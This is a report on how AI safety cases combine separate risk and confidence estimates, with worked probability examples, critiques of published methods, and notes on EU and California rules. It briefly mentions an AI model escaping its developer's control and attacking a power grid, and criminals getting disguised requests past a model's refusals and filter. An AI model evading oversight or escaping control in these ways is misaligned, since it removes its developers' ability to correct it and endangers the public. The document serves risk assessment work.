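# Avoiding double counting and hidden dependence when AI safety cases combine separate risk estimates

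## What is an AI safety case, and how can combining its estimates go wrong?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries routinely write them, and researchers, governments and AI developers are now adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides.

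Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In the example they sketch, the scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, together with its safeguards. The objective requires the developer to show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, and the evidence includes test results, expert consultation and reports from outside testers. The conclusion of a safety case, such as "this release is acceptably safe", is called its top claim, and the claims that support it are called subclaims.

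The subclaims usually rest on several separate estimates, such as how capable the model is, how likely each route to harm is, and how often each safeguard fails. Different teams often produce these estimates using different methods, and the combined estimate can be badly wrong even when each one is right.

### Safety cases and risk models

Many of these estimates come from a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios, then estimating how likely each one is and how severe its harm would be. Each scenario is one specified path from a starting event to a harm. An AI model's score on a test of hacking skill is an input to this work, but it isn't enough to estimate the expected harm, which also depends on who the attackers are and what they attack.

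Someone writing a safety case works in a different direction, from a claim back to the least evidence that would credibly support it. Touzet and colleagues therefore warn against using one in place of the other. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that a logically compelling case can hide a range of failures that nobody examined.

A risk model can still support a safety case. For example, a developer's case may include the subclaim that the developer has identified, estimated and mitigated all the key hazards. Touzet and colleagues point out that the scenarios and estimates from a risk model can serve as evidence for this, alongside testing or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). The long calculation behind an estimate then appears as a single line in the argument, and a reviewer who sees only the final figure cannot tell which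 assumptions produced it.

### Three ideas from probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B|A). A commuter might be late for work on 5% of days overall but on 60% of the days when the usual train does not run, so P(late | no train) is 0.6. If the train does not run on 2% of days, the chance that the train is missing and the commuter is late on a given day is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. This rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), always holds.

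Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. A coin toss and a die roll are independent, so P(B|A) equals P(B), and the probability of both is P(A) × P(B). Power cuts in two neighbouring houses that share a cable are dependent, because when one loses power, the other nearly always does too. If each house loses power on one evening in a hundred, the probability that both lose it on the same evening is close to one in a hundred, but multiplying the separate probabilities would give one in ten thousand.

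Mutually exclusive events cannot happen together. For example, one roll of a die cannot show both a two and a five. Such events are strongly dependent, because once the die shows a two, the chance of a five drops from one in six to zero. People often mistake them for independent events.

### One misuse example, drawn as two trees

Risk analysts commonly lay out their scenarios as trees, and the two main kinds are fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, which are joined by gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the causes below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. An event tree works forwards from a starting event, branching at each point where something can go well or badly. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first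 large-scale use of both kinds was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model publicly and worries that criminals will use it to write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) and shut down a hospital's computers. All the numbers below are invented.

The fault tree shows how the criminals could get their emails. It has an OR gate at the top because either of two routes is enough. In the first, they steal the model and run it without safeguards, which has probability 0.01. In the second, they get the emails from the public version. This route needs an AND gate because two failures must occur together. The model must fail to refuse (0.1), and a filter that scans its output must miss the emails (0.2). If these failures are independent, the second route has probability 0.1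 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability that at least one route works is slightly under 0.03, because adding 0.01 and 0.02 double counts attempts in which both would work.

The event tree then starts from a serious attempt on the hospital. The fault tree supplies its first branch. Touzet and colleagues describe this as the typical way of combining the two techniques. The later branches have conditional probabilities. If the criminals have the emails, the chance that they get into the hospital's network is 0.5, and if they get in, the chance that they shut it down is 0.2.

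| What happens in one attempt | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The criminals never get the emails | 1 − 0.03 | 0.970 |
| They get the emails, but the hospital blocks them | 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.015 |
| They break in, but staff contain the damage | 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.012 |
| They shut the hospital's computers down | 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.003 |

The four outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover everything that can happen, so their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the developer's safety case contains the subclaim that the chance of a shutdown is below 0.005 per attempt. The risk model gives 0.003, so the subclaim passes.

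### Three ways to get the total wrong

One error is to enter the same risk under two headings. Some of the developer's staff might list the hospital shutdown as a public health risk, while colleagues list it as a public security risk. If someone adds the two entries, this double counting raises the total from 0.003 to 0.006 and the subclaim fails, although nothing about the model has changed. The error is easy to make because lists of AI risks tend to overlap. Jackson and colleagues note many overlapping entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue.

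Another error is to treat linked events as independent. Suppose the output filter is a copy of the main model with some extra training. A disguised request that gets past the model's refusals will then often get past the filter too. Say the filter misses 80% of the emails in those cases. Both safeguards then fail with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, four times the earlier figure. The chance of a shutdown rises from 0.003 to about 0.009, so the subclaim fails by a wide margin. Testers could have correctly measured the filter's miss rate as 20% on an ordinary sample of harmful emails without noticing that the two safeguards tend to fail on the same requests.

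In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, the safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) raise this concern about real systems. They expect two "different" models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, and they ask whether a safeguard adapted from the same underlying model would inherit that model's weaknesses.

When safeguards tend to fail together, assuming independence makes the risk look too small at an AND gate and too big at an OR gate. For example, if two routes to the emails each work 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a 19% chance that at least one works, but the chance is only 10% if the same trick opens both. The AND case is more worrying for AI safety cases because developers often rely on several safeguards at once.

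Later attempts can also depend on earlier ones. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who learns from a hundred failures before trying again. An analyst who treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance that one eventually does.

The remaining error is to apply a discount twice. Suppose red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test the finished product with both refusals and the filter switched on, and obtain the emails in 8% of tries. That 8% already includes the filter's effect, but an analyst might multiply it again by the 20% that the filter lets through and get 1.6%. The estimated chance of a shutdown then falls from about 0.009 to 0.0026, and a subclaim that should fail passes. Applying a discount twice always lowers the total. Caution can also be applied twice. If each team rounds its own figure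 up to be safe and the final author then adds a safety margin for the same uncertainty, the total comes out too high.

Some errors raise the total risk estimate and others lower it, so they can partly cancel, and a plausible total is weak evidence that the calculation is sound. An overestimate may lead a developer to delay a release or spend money on the wrong safeguard, while an underestimate can lead it to deploy a system that fails the developer's own standard.

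### What the law now requires

Until recently, a developer could avoid these problems by not estimating risk at all, but that is becoming harder for the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) said that, for providers who sign, the Commission would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

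Under Measure 3.3 of the Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories model each systemic risk using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". Under Measure 3.4, they also use state-of-the-art methods to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but names no method. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on an expert workshop, find no consensus on what the state of the art is.

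Estimates may also be purely qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical", but they still have to be combined. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and it gives no rule for deriving the overall judgement from the individual ones. Someone still has to judge whether three "moderate" risks are acceptable together, and whether any of them overlap.

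The Code's structure leaves room for the errors above. It lists five types of risk, including public health and public security, and describes them as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". Measure 7.3 also requires signatories to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its full tested capability. This is sensible, but it presents two sets of figures together, one of which already includes the discount for safeguards.

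The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

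California's Senate Bill 53 is less specific, as it does not prescribe a modelling method or require a probability. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

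The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A model that escaped and then attacked a power grid would fit both descriptions. This overlap doesn't matter for the legal definition, where either is enough, but a developer who estimated the two risks separately and added the estimates would count that incident twice.

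SB 53 remains in force, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It may become stricter. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, but also that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. For now, developers in the US and Europe have to assess these risks but can largely choose how to calculate them.

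## When may probabilities be added, multiplied or averaged?

The hospital risk model combined probabilities of events, such as a filter missing a phishing email. A safety case also has to combine degrees of confidence, because its top claim depends on subclaims that nobody can be certain of. An assessor who is 90% sure of one subclaim and 80% sure of another needs a rule for how sure to be of the conclusion.

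Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) set out rules for combining probabilities in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and reviewing safety cases. They define confidence in a claim as the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and doubt as one minus confidence, so ordinary probability theory applies. The right rule depends on whether the conclusion needs all the subclaims or only one of them, and on how the subclaims depend on each other.

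### How far dependence can move a total

Adding P(A) to P(B) counts twice the cases in which both A and B happen. Subtracting those cases once gives a rule that always holds:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is zero for mutually exclusive events, so their probabilities can simply be added. For independent events it is P(A) × P(B).

Someone who knows P(A) and P(B) but not how the events are linked can still put limits on P(A and B) and P(A or B). P(A and B) is at most the smaller of the two probabilities, because A and B cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. Since P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) and cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that figure is negative. By the same rule, P(A or B) is at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

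| | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative | The smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| A or B | The larger of P(A) and P(B) | P(A) + P(B), or 1 if the sum is more than 1 |

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. They hold however the two events depend on each other, and for any two probabilities, each limit can be reached under some pattern of dependence.

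In the hospital example, the two safeguards failed 10% and 20% of the time. A developer who knew nothing about how these failures were linked could still say that the chance of both safeguards failing together is between 0 and 10%. The 8% for a filter copied from the main model is close to the worst case.

For rare events, wrongly multiplying probabilities can cause a much larger relative error than wrongly adding them. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand attempts. Multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail, but the true chance could be as high as one in a thousand, so the product could understate the risk by a factor of a thousand. The chance that at least one fails is between one and two in a thousand, so adding overstates it by a factor of two at most.

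### When the conclusion needs every subclaim

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried out two of the rules on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. Developers cannot test a model in advance for types of attack that nobody has thought of, so this part of the argument relies on catching them after release. It claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. The claim rests on three subclaims, with confidence figures that Barrett and colleagues made up for illustration:

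- **Detection:** monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (48%).
- **Revision:** the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection (81%).
- **Removal:** the developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false (56%).

The *conditional chain* multiplies the chance of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded:

P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision)

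This applies the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) twice, so it is correct however the events depend on each other. It suits sequential stages if someone can estimate the conditional probabilities.

The *product* rule multiplies the separate confidences, c₁ × c₂ × c₃, and is correct if the subclaims are independent. Here it gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.

The *sum of doubts* gives a floor instead of an estimate. Confidence in the conclusion is at least 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), where each d is the doubt about one subclaim, or zero if that figure is negative. This is the Fréchet lower bound for "and", extended to three claims. It suits an argument whose subclaims share a team, a dataset or an assumption in ways nobody has measured. Here the doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the floor is zero.

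Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined these figures and concluded that 22% is exact. The five days for revision start at detection, and the one day for removal starts when the top claim fails, so they read the figures as already conditional on the earlier stages. This makes the product and the chain the same calculation. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it holds only if the assessors meant their numbers that way. Someone who gives 81% for revision may be picturing the team in an ordinary week rather than the week after it spots a new kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues warn that all three functions may share one budget and one team.

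Barrett and colleagues also mistakenly write that the chance of at least one subclaim being false equals the sum of the doubts if the doubts are independent. The correct condition is that the doubts are mutually exclusive. With two doubts of 10% each, the chance is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if they are independent and 20% if they are mutually exclusive. The difference is small here, but the mistake leads Barrett and colleagues to list independence among the assumptions behind the rule. A reader might then discard the sum of doubts when subclaims depend on each other, which is when it is most useful.

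The figures of 48%, 81% and 56% are themselves products of confidence in some evidence and confidence in a sideclaim, which is a condition under which a step in the argument holds. The 56% for removal combines a test of the shutdown procedure (80%) with the sideclaim that the test resembled real conditions (70%). A seventh figure covers the sideclaim that the three stages follow one another without delay (80%). Bloomfield and Rushby leave it out of their reanalysis, and including it lowers the total from 22% to 17%.

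Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven parts are equally certain, each needs 99.27% confidence under the product rule, or 99.29% if the doubts are added. The two results are close because doubts this small hardly overlap. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be extremely difficult to reach, and this fragment is only a small part of a safety case. With 70 parts instead of seven, each would need about 99.93%. Strong positive dependence between the doubts would make the target easier to reach. If a single shared cause explained all seven doubts, 95% confidence in each part would be enough.

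Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended the product and the sum of doubts for general use, but they now keep them for special cases. They found that the totals were always very low at the top of an argument and hardly reflected its structure. A low total doesn't necessarily mean the rule is wrong, because a conclusion that needs seven uncertain things to all be true is itself uncertain.

Some dependence is too complex for a simple chain. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program and its test oracle (the reference used to judge whether a test result is correct). Both come from the same specification, so a mistake in it can make both wrong. For cases like this, Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. Each quantity has a probability table.

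In the paper's invented example, the specification is wrong 1% of the time. A wrong specification raises the chance of a faulty program from 1% to 50%, and the chance of a faulty oracle from 5% to 98%. Adding the cases of a correct and a wrong specification, the chance that both program and oracle are faulty is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.98, or about 0.0054. Overall, the program is faulty 1.5% of the time and the oracle 5.9%. Multiplying those two figures, as if the faults were independent, gives 0.0009, about a sixth of the correct value.

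### When one subclaim would be enough

Sometimes a developer has two separate arguments for the same claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but that a fault might trigger. Testing gives 95% confidence in this claim, and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, gives 90%.

If the two methods fail independently, their doubts multiply. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this rule the *product of doubts* and use it for diverse support, where the methods rest on different foundations. The product rule, which multiplies confidences, would give only 85.5%, because it calculates the chance that both methods are right, while the conclusion holds if either one is.

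Bloomfield and Rushby still want reviewers to accept both arguments before anyone calculates confidence. They treat each argument as ruling out some of the ways the conclusion could be false. Confidence then depends on how much at least one argument rules out, so the calculation follows the rule for "or" even though reviewers must accept both arguments.

The combined confidence from two arguments depends on how much they overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby consider two subclaims, each held with 49% confidence. If the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.51 × 0.51, or 74%. It stays at 49% if the arguments rule out exactly the same problems, and reaches 98% if they rule out entirely different ones.

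They add that assuming independence can cause a larger error when confidence is low. This is true of the confidence figure, but safety depends on the doubt, which grows by a larger factor when confidence is high. At 49% confidence, complete overlap raises the doubt from 26% to 51%, about double. In the testing example, it raises the doubt from 0.5% to 5%, a factor of ten. A wrong assumption of independence is therefore most serious for a developer who relies on several strong safeguards. Whether diverse methods fail independently is an empirical question.

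For complete overlap, confidence in the conclusion should equal the highest confidence among the subclaims. This maximum is the Fréchet lower limit for "or". It applies when one method checks only things that the other has already checked, such as when a second test set is drawn entirely from the first. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contained support. They see little use for such arguments in themselves, but they recommend the maximum as a cautious lower bound when nobody can justify independence.

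### When the subclaims cover separate cases

A *weighted average* is right when the subclaims deal with different situations and exactly one of those situations applies. The assessor multiplies confidence in each situation by that situation's share of the total and adds the results:

confidence = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + w₃ × c₃, where the weights add up to 1

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to a system with two hazards. They put 60% of the risk on the first hazard occurring alone, 30% on the second occurring alone, and 10% on everything else, including both at once. The third case is needed to cover every possibility. Confidence in the system's safety is 90% in the first case, 95% in the second and 80% in the third. Multiplying each confidence by its case's share of the risk and adding the results gives 0.54 + 0.285 + 0.08 = 0.905, or 90.5%. The results can be added because the three cases are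 mutually exclusive.

The averaged figure of 90.5% is the confidence that the system copes on one occasion, when only one of the three situations arises. Often, though, the top claim is that the system copes with all three. Every subclaim must then hold, and by the Fréchet bounds confidence lies between 65% and 80%. Averaging is wrong for this stronger claim, because no pattern of dependence between the subclaims could produce 90.5%.

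### One set of numbers, seven answers

To compare the rules, Bloomfield and Rushby apply them all to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the conditional chain, they also assume that confidence in the second subclaim is 0.89 if the first is true, and that confidence in the third is 0.95 if the first two are true. In the formulas below, c stands for confidence, d for doubt and w for weight.

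| Rule | Formula | Dependence it assumes | A case it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | None; this is the lowest possible value | All must hold, links unknown | 0.55 |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | Subclaims are independent | All must hold, no shared causes | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × (c₂ given c₁) × (c₃ given both) | Whatever the conditional figures express | Stages in a sequence | 0.761 |
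| Simple average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ÷ 3 | Cases are mutually exclusive and equally weighted | Equally important operating conditions | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Cases are mutually exclusive | Operating conditions of unequal importance | 0.86 |
| Maximum | The largest c | Support overlaps completely | One check contains the others | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Doubts are independent | Several different methods for one claim | 0.997 |

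Bloomfield and Rushby give the weighted average as 0.865, but their formula gives 0.86. It uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the subclaims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, respectively.

Confidence figures of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 can give a combined confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, a 150-fold difference in the remaining doubt. Most of that spread comes from the choice of combination rule rather than from dependence. If all three subclaims must hold, the Fréchet bounds put the combined confidence between 0.55 and 0.8. An average always falls between the lowest and highest figures, here 0.8 and 0.9. If one subclaim is enough, the combined confidence lies between 0.9 and 1. Whatever the starting figures, these ranges can meet at their ends but never overlap. Later work on dependence therefore can't correct the error of an assessor who mistakes "all must hold" for "one is enough".

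How the subclaims depend on each other determines where the total falls within its possible range. When nobody knows how they are linked, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the total under several assumptions about dependence and investigating further if the difference matters.

### When extra evidence lowers the total

The testing example has a sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent. For 90% confidence in this sideclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 0.995 by 0.9 to get 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so on this calculation, adding static analysis lowers confidence that the program has no unreachable code, even though static analysis also found none.

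Splitting the calculation into two cases shows what went wrong. Either the methods are independent, with probability 0.9, or they aren't, with probability 0.1:

confidence = 0.9 × (confidence if independent) + 0.1 × (confidence if not)

Multiplying by 0.9 keeps the first part and sets the second to zero. That amounts to saying that if the two methods share a weakness, the program certainly contains unreachable code. At worst, however, a shared weakness makes static analysis redundant, and the assessor still has the tests. The Fréchet lower limit for "or" is then 95%, so confidence is at least

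0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

The doubt is under 1%, compared with more than 10% under Bloomfield and Rushby's method. This assumes that testing deserves 95% confidence whether or not the methods are independent. If finding that the methods are not independent would also discredit the tests, the assessor should use a figure lower than 95%, but it need not be zero.

Multiplying by the sideclaim's probability is correct when the conclusion would have no support if the sideclaim were false. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testers measure how much of a program their tests cover, and the sideclaim is that they measured the version that actually runs. If they measured something else, the result doesn't support the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby use the correct general form at the end of their report, where they estimate a system's overall risk by adding two terms. The first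 is the risk if the safety argument is right, multiplied by the probability that it is right, and the second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the probability that it is wrong.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) have the assessor estimate confidence in the conclusion of each link in an argument twice, once assuming the premise holds and once assuming it fails. They also mark each assumption as used when it enters the calculation, so that nobody discounts for it again further up the argument. This guards against one form of double counting.

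A second estimate helps only if someone thinks about it. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues assume that a conclusion is false whenever its supporting premise is false. They call this assumption conservative, but in the testing example it would produce the 89.5% figure again. They also acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, such as when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model, and they leave a systematic treatment of this to future work.

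Leaving out the second part can also be deliberate. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) argues that people can rarely estimate how likely a conclusion is when its premises are false, so it calculates only a lower limit. Here, 89.5% is a correct lower limit but a poor one, because testing alone already guarantees 95%, and it should not appear in a safety case as the best estimate.

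### Objections to quantified confidence

Assuming too much confidence in a conclusion when one of its premises fails is just as harmful as assuming none. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines a published Bayesian network in which the claim that a system is safe depends partly on having a complete list of hazards. Cutting confidence that the list is complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. This implies that the network gives about 86% confidence in safety even when the list is certainly incomplete.

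Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined twelve techniques and found implausible results for nine. For two others they had no published example they could reproduce, and for the last they found the example unsuitable. They started from each technique's own worked example and changed a few details, so that its defenders couldn't easily blame misuse.

One of their objections is that good evidence can mask bad evidence. They extended one published example to 21 hazards, then replaced the favourable evidence about a single hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence. The calculated support for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. A failed check on one hazard should stop a release until someone investigates the failure.

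Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this could not happen under their method. Before anyone calculates confidence, reviewers decide whether each subclaim is true and whether the conclusion follows, so a subclaim with strong evidence against it would fail. This answers the extreme case, but a moderately weak subclaim might pass. Suppose that 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 70%. Their simple average is 97.6%, but confidence in a conclusion that needs all twenty should not exceed 70%. Reviewing the logic first doesn't prevent this mistake unless the reviewers also check that averaging is the right rule.

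Another objection is that the total can depend on how analysts divide up the hazards. In the example with one badly supported hazard, Graydon and Holloway merged 19 well-supported hazards into a single hazard. The calculated support fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence about its behaviour had changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version, in which two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and say that each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence than the whole. A more direct answer is to keep the weights fixed. If the original subclaim carried half the weight, its ten pieces should share that half, and the average stays at 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway anticipated this kind of reply, observing that the published examples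 with weighted hazards all used equal weights and that the papers offered no other guidance on choosing them.

Graydon and Holloway's broadest objection is that engineers have failure records for many physical components but no comparable data on how well a given kind of test supports a given kind of claim. The inputs are therefore mostly expert judgements, and people may trust a precise-looking total more than those judgements justify. A worked example that gives a sensible answer does not show that a method is reliable. The main empirical support they found was one experiment with 31 students and one survey of 21 safety experts, and they considered neither sufficient to justify relying on the calculated numbers when deciding whether to put a system into service.

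Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. They point to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where managers relied on risk figures that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns. They add that words can mislead too, as when people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. They want numbers to supplement a review of the argument, mainly by comparing one argument with another and showing where more evidence would help most. But of 19 practitioners in interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

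The 89.5% result gives the critics another example of an implausible total. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute most of the earlier failures to calculations on unsound arguments, but they present the testing argument as an ordinary use of their method. The error is in one multiplication and is easy to correct, but finding it required a comparison with testing alone. Graydon and Holloway proposed more demanding checks, such as whether different people applying a method to the same argument get similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence later have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their rules with derivations and worked examples but report no such trials.

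## When do two failure categories count the same risk twice?

An analyst can add up probabilities of harm if every harmful event belongs to exactly one category. Lists of AI risks rarely meet this condition, because they mix different kinds of category. Some describe who caused the harm, some describe the method, and some describe the safeguard that failed. If criminals steal a model and use it to attack a hospital before anyone notices, the incident counts as misuse by outsiders, model theft and a monitoring failure.

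The MIT AI Risk Repository has this problem. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they built the catalogue. By March 2026, it held 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The hospital attack fits three of the subdomains, which cover security weaknesses in AI systems, people who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and AI with dangerous capabilities, including hacking.

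Slattery and colleagues say that their domains are not mutually exclusive. When an entry fitted several domains, they filed it under the most relevant one, but two entries with different labels can still describe the same event. The source lists also give the same concern different names, and they use some names for more than one concern. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on people.

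The repository doesn't record how likely each risk is, so the overlap does little harm in the catalogue. But Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist and using the taxonomies to structure safety cases. A developer who gave each subdomain a probability and added them up would count some incidents several times.

### Counting the overlap once

Suppose a developer estimates two risks for the coming year, and that at most one serious incident will happen in that time. The figures are invented. There is a 3% chance that someone causes serious harm with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are enough to run a copy of it). There is a 4% chance that outsiders cause serious harm by misusing the model. These add up to 7%, but both include the 2% chance that outsiders do it with stolen weights. By the rule for "or", the correct total is:

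3% + 4% − 2% = 5%

The extension of this rule to any number of categories is called inclusion and exclusion. For three categories it is:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

Say another team estimates a 4% chance of serious harm that monitoring should have caught but missed. That includes a 1% chance of accidents involving neither theft nor outsiders. Each pair of categories overlaps by 2%, which includes a 1% chance of an incident that fits all three. The three estimates add up to 11%, and subtracting the three overlaps leaves 5%. This is too low, because incidents that fit all three categories were added three times and then subtracted three times. Adding back their 1% gives the correct total of 6%.

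The calculation soon becomes impractical as categories are added. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) considers a site with two reactors and a pool of spent fuel. Damage could involve any one of these sources, any two, or all three, which makes seven combinations. With n categories there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so 24 categories have almost 17 million. An analyst can stop early and still get limits on the total. It is at most the plain sum and at least the sum minus all the pairwise overlaps, so in the example it must lie between 5% and 11%.

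### Sorting events so that they cannot overlap

It is often easier to define the categories from the start so that they don't overlap. There are several ways to do this for the two original estimates.

| Method | Categories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by one attribute, such as who did it | Outsiders 4%, employees 1% | 5% |
| Add a class for "both" | Theft only 1%, outsiders only 2%, both 2% | 5% |
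| Sort by first cause | Theft 3%, misuse without theft 2% | 5% |

To sort by one attribute, the analyst gives every event one answer to a single question. Slattery and colleagues do this in a second classification, which records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option. Answers to the same question don't overlap, but answers to different questions do, so adding human-caused risks to post-deployment risks would again count some twice. Slattery and colleagues could not clearly attribute 21% of the risks they coded to either a human or an AI. A developer who wants a total has to estimate the "other" class too.

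A "both" class is useful when the two events together are worse than either alone, as when two reactors release radiation instead of one. It also shows how much risk each measure could remove. In the example, preventing theft could remove up to 3 percentage points, 2 of which are in the "both" class.

Sorting by first cause suits event trees, which begin with a starting event. If an earthquake starts a fire in a reactor building, analysts can count the accident under earthquakes and leave it out of the fire total. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) define dozens of such hazards in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into events and gives each a probability.) Some of their definitions prevent overlap,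 such as "high winds", which excludes hurricanes and tornadoes. Other definitions overlap, such as that of a hurricane, which includes storm surges and tornadoes even though both have their own entries.

Drouin and colleagues also describe how analysts group similar starting events and model each group with characteristics at least as severe as those of any member. If each event goes into only one group, this method avoids double counting, although the total tends to be somewhat high.

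The analyst also has to decide how far back to look for the first cause. According to the IAEA, a tsunami belongs in the earthquake model if the same earthquake shakes the plant, and in the flooding model if the earthquake was far away. Analysts still have no agreed method for setting that distance. In AI, someone could trace almost any harm back to competition between developers. A more useful starting point might be the first departure from normal operation, such as a theft or a successful attempt to bypass the model's refusals.

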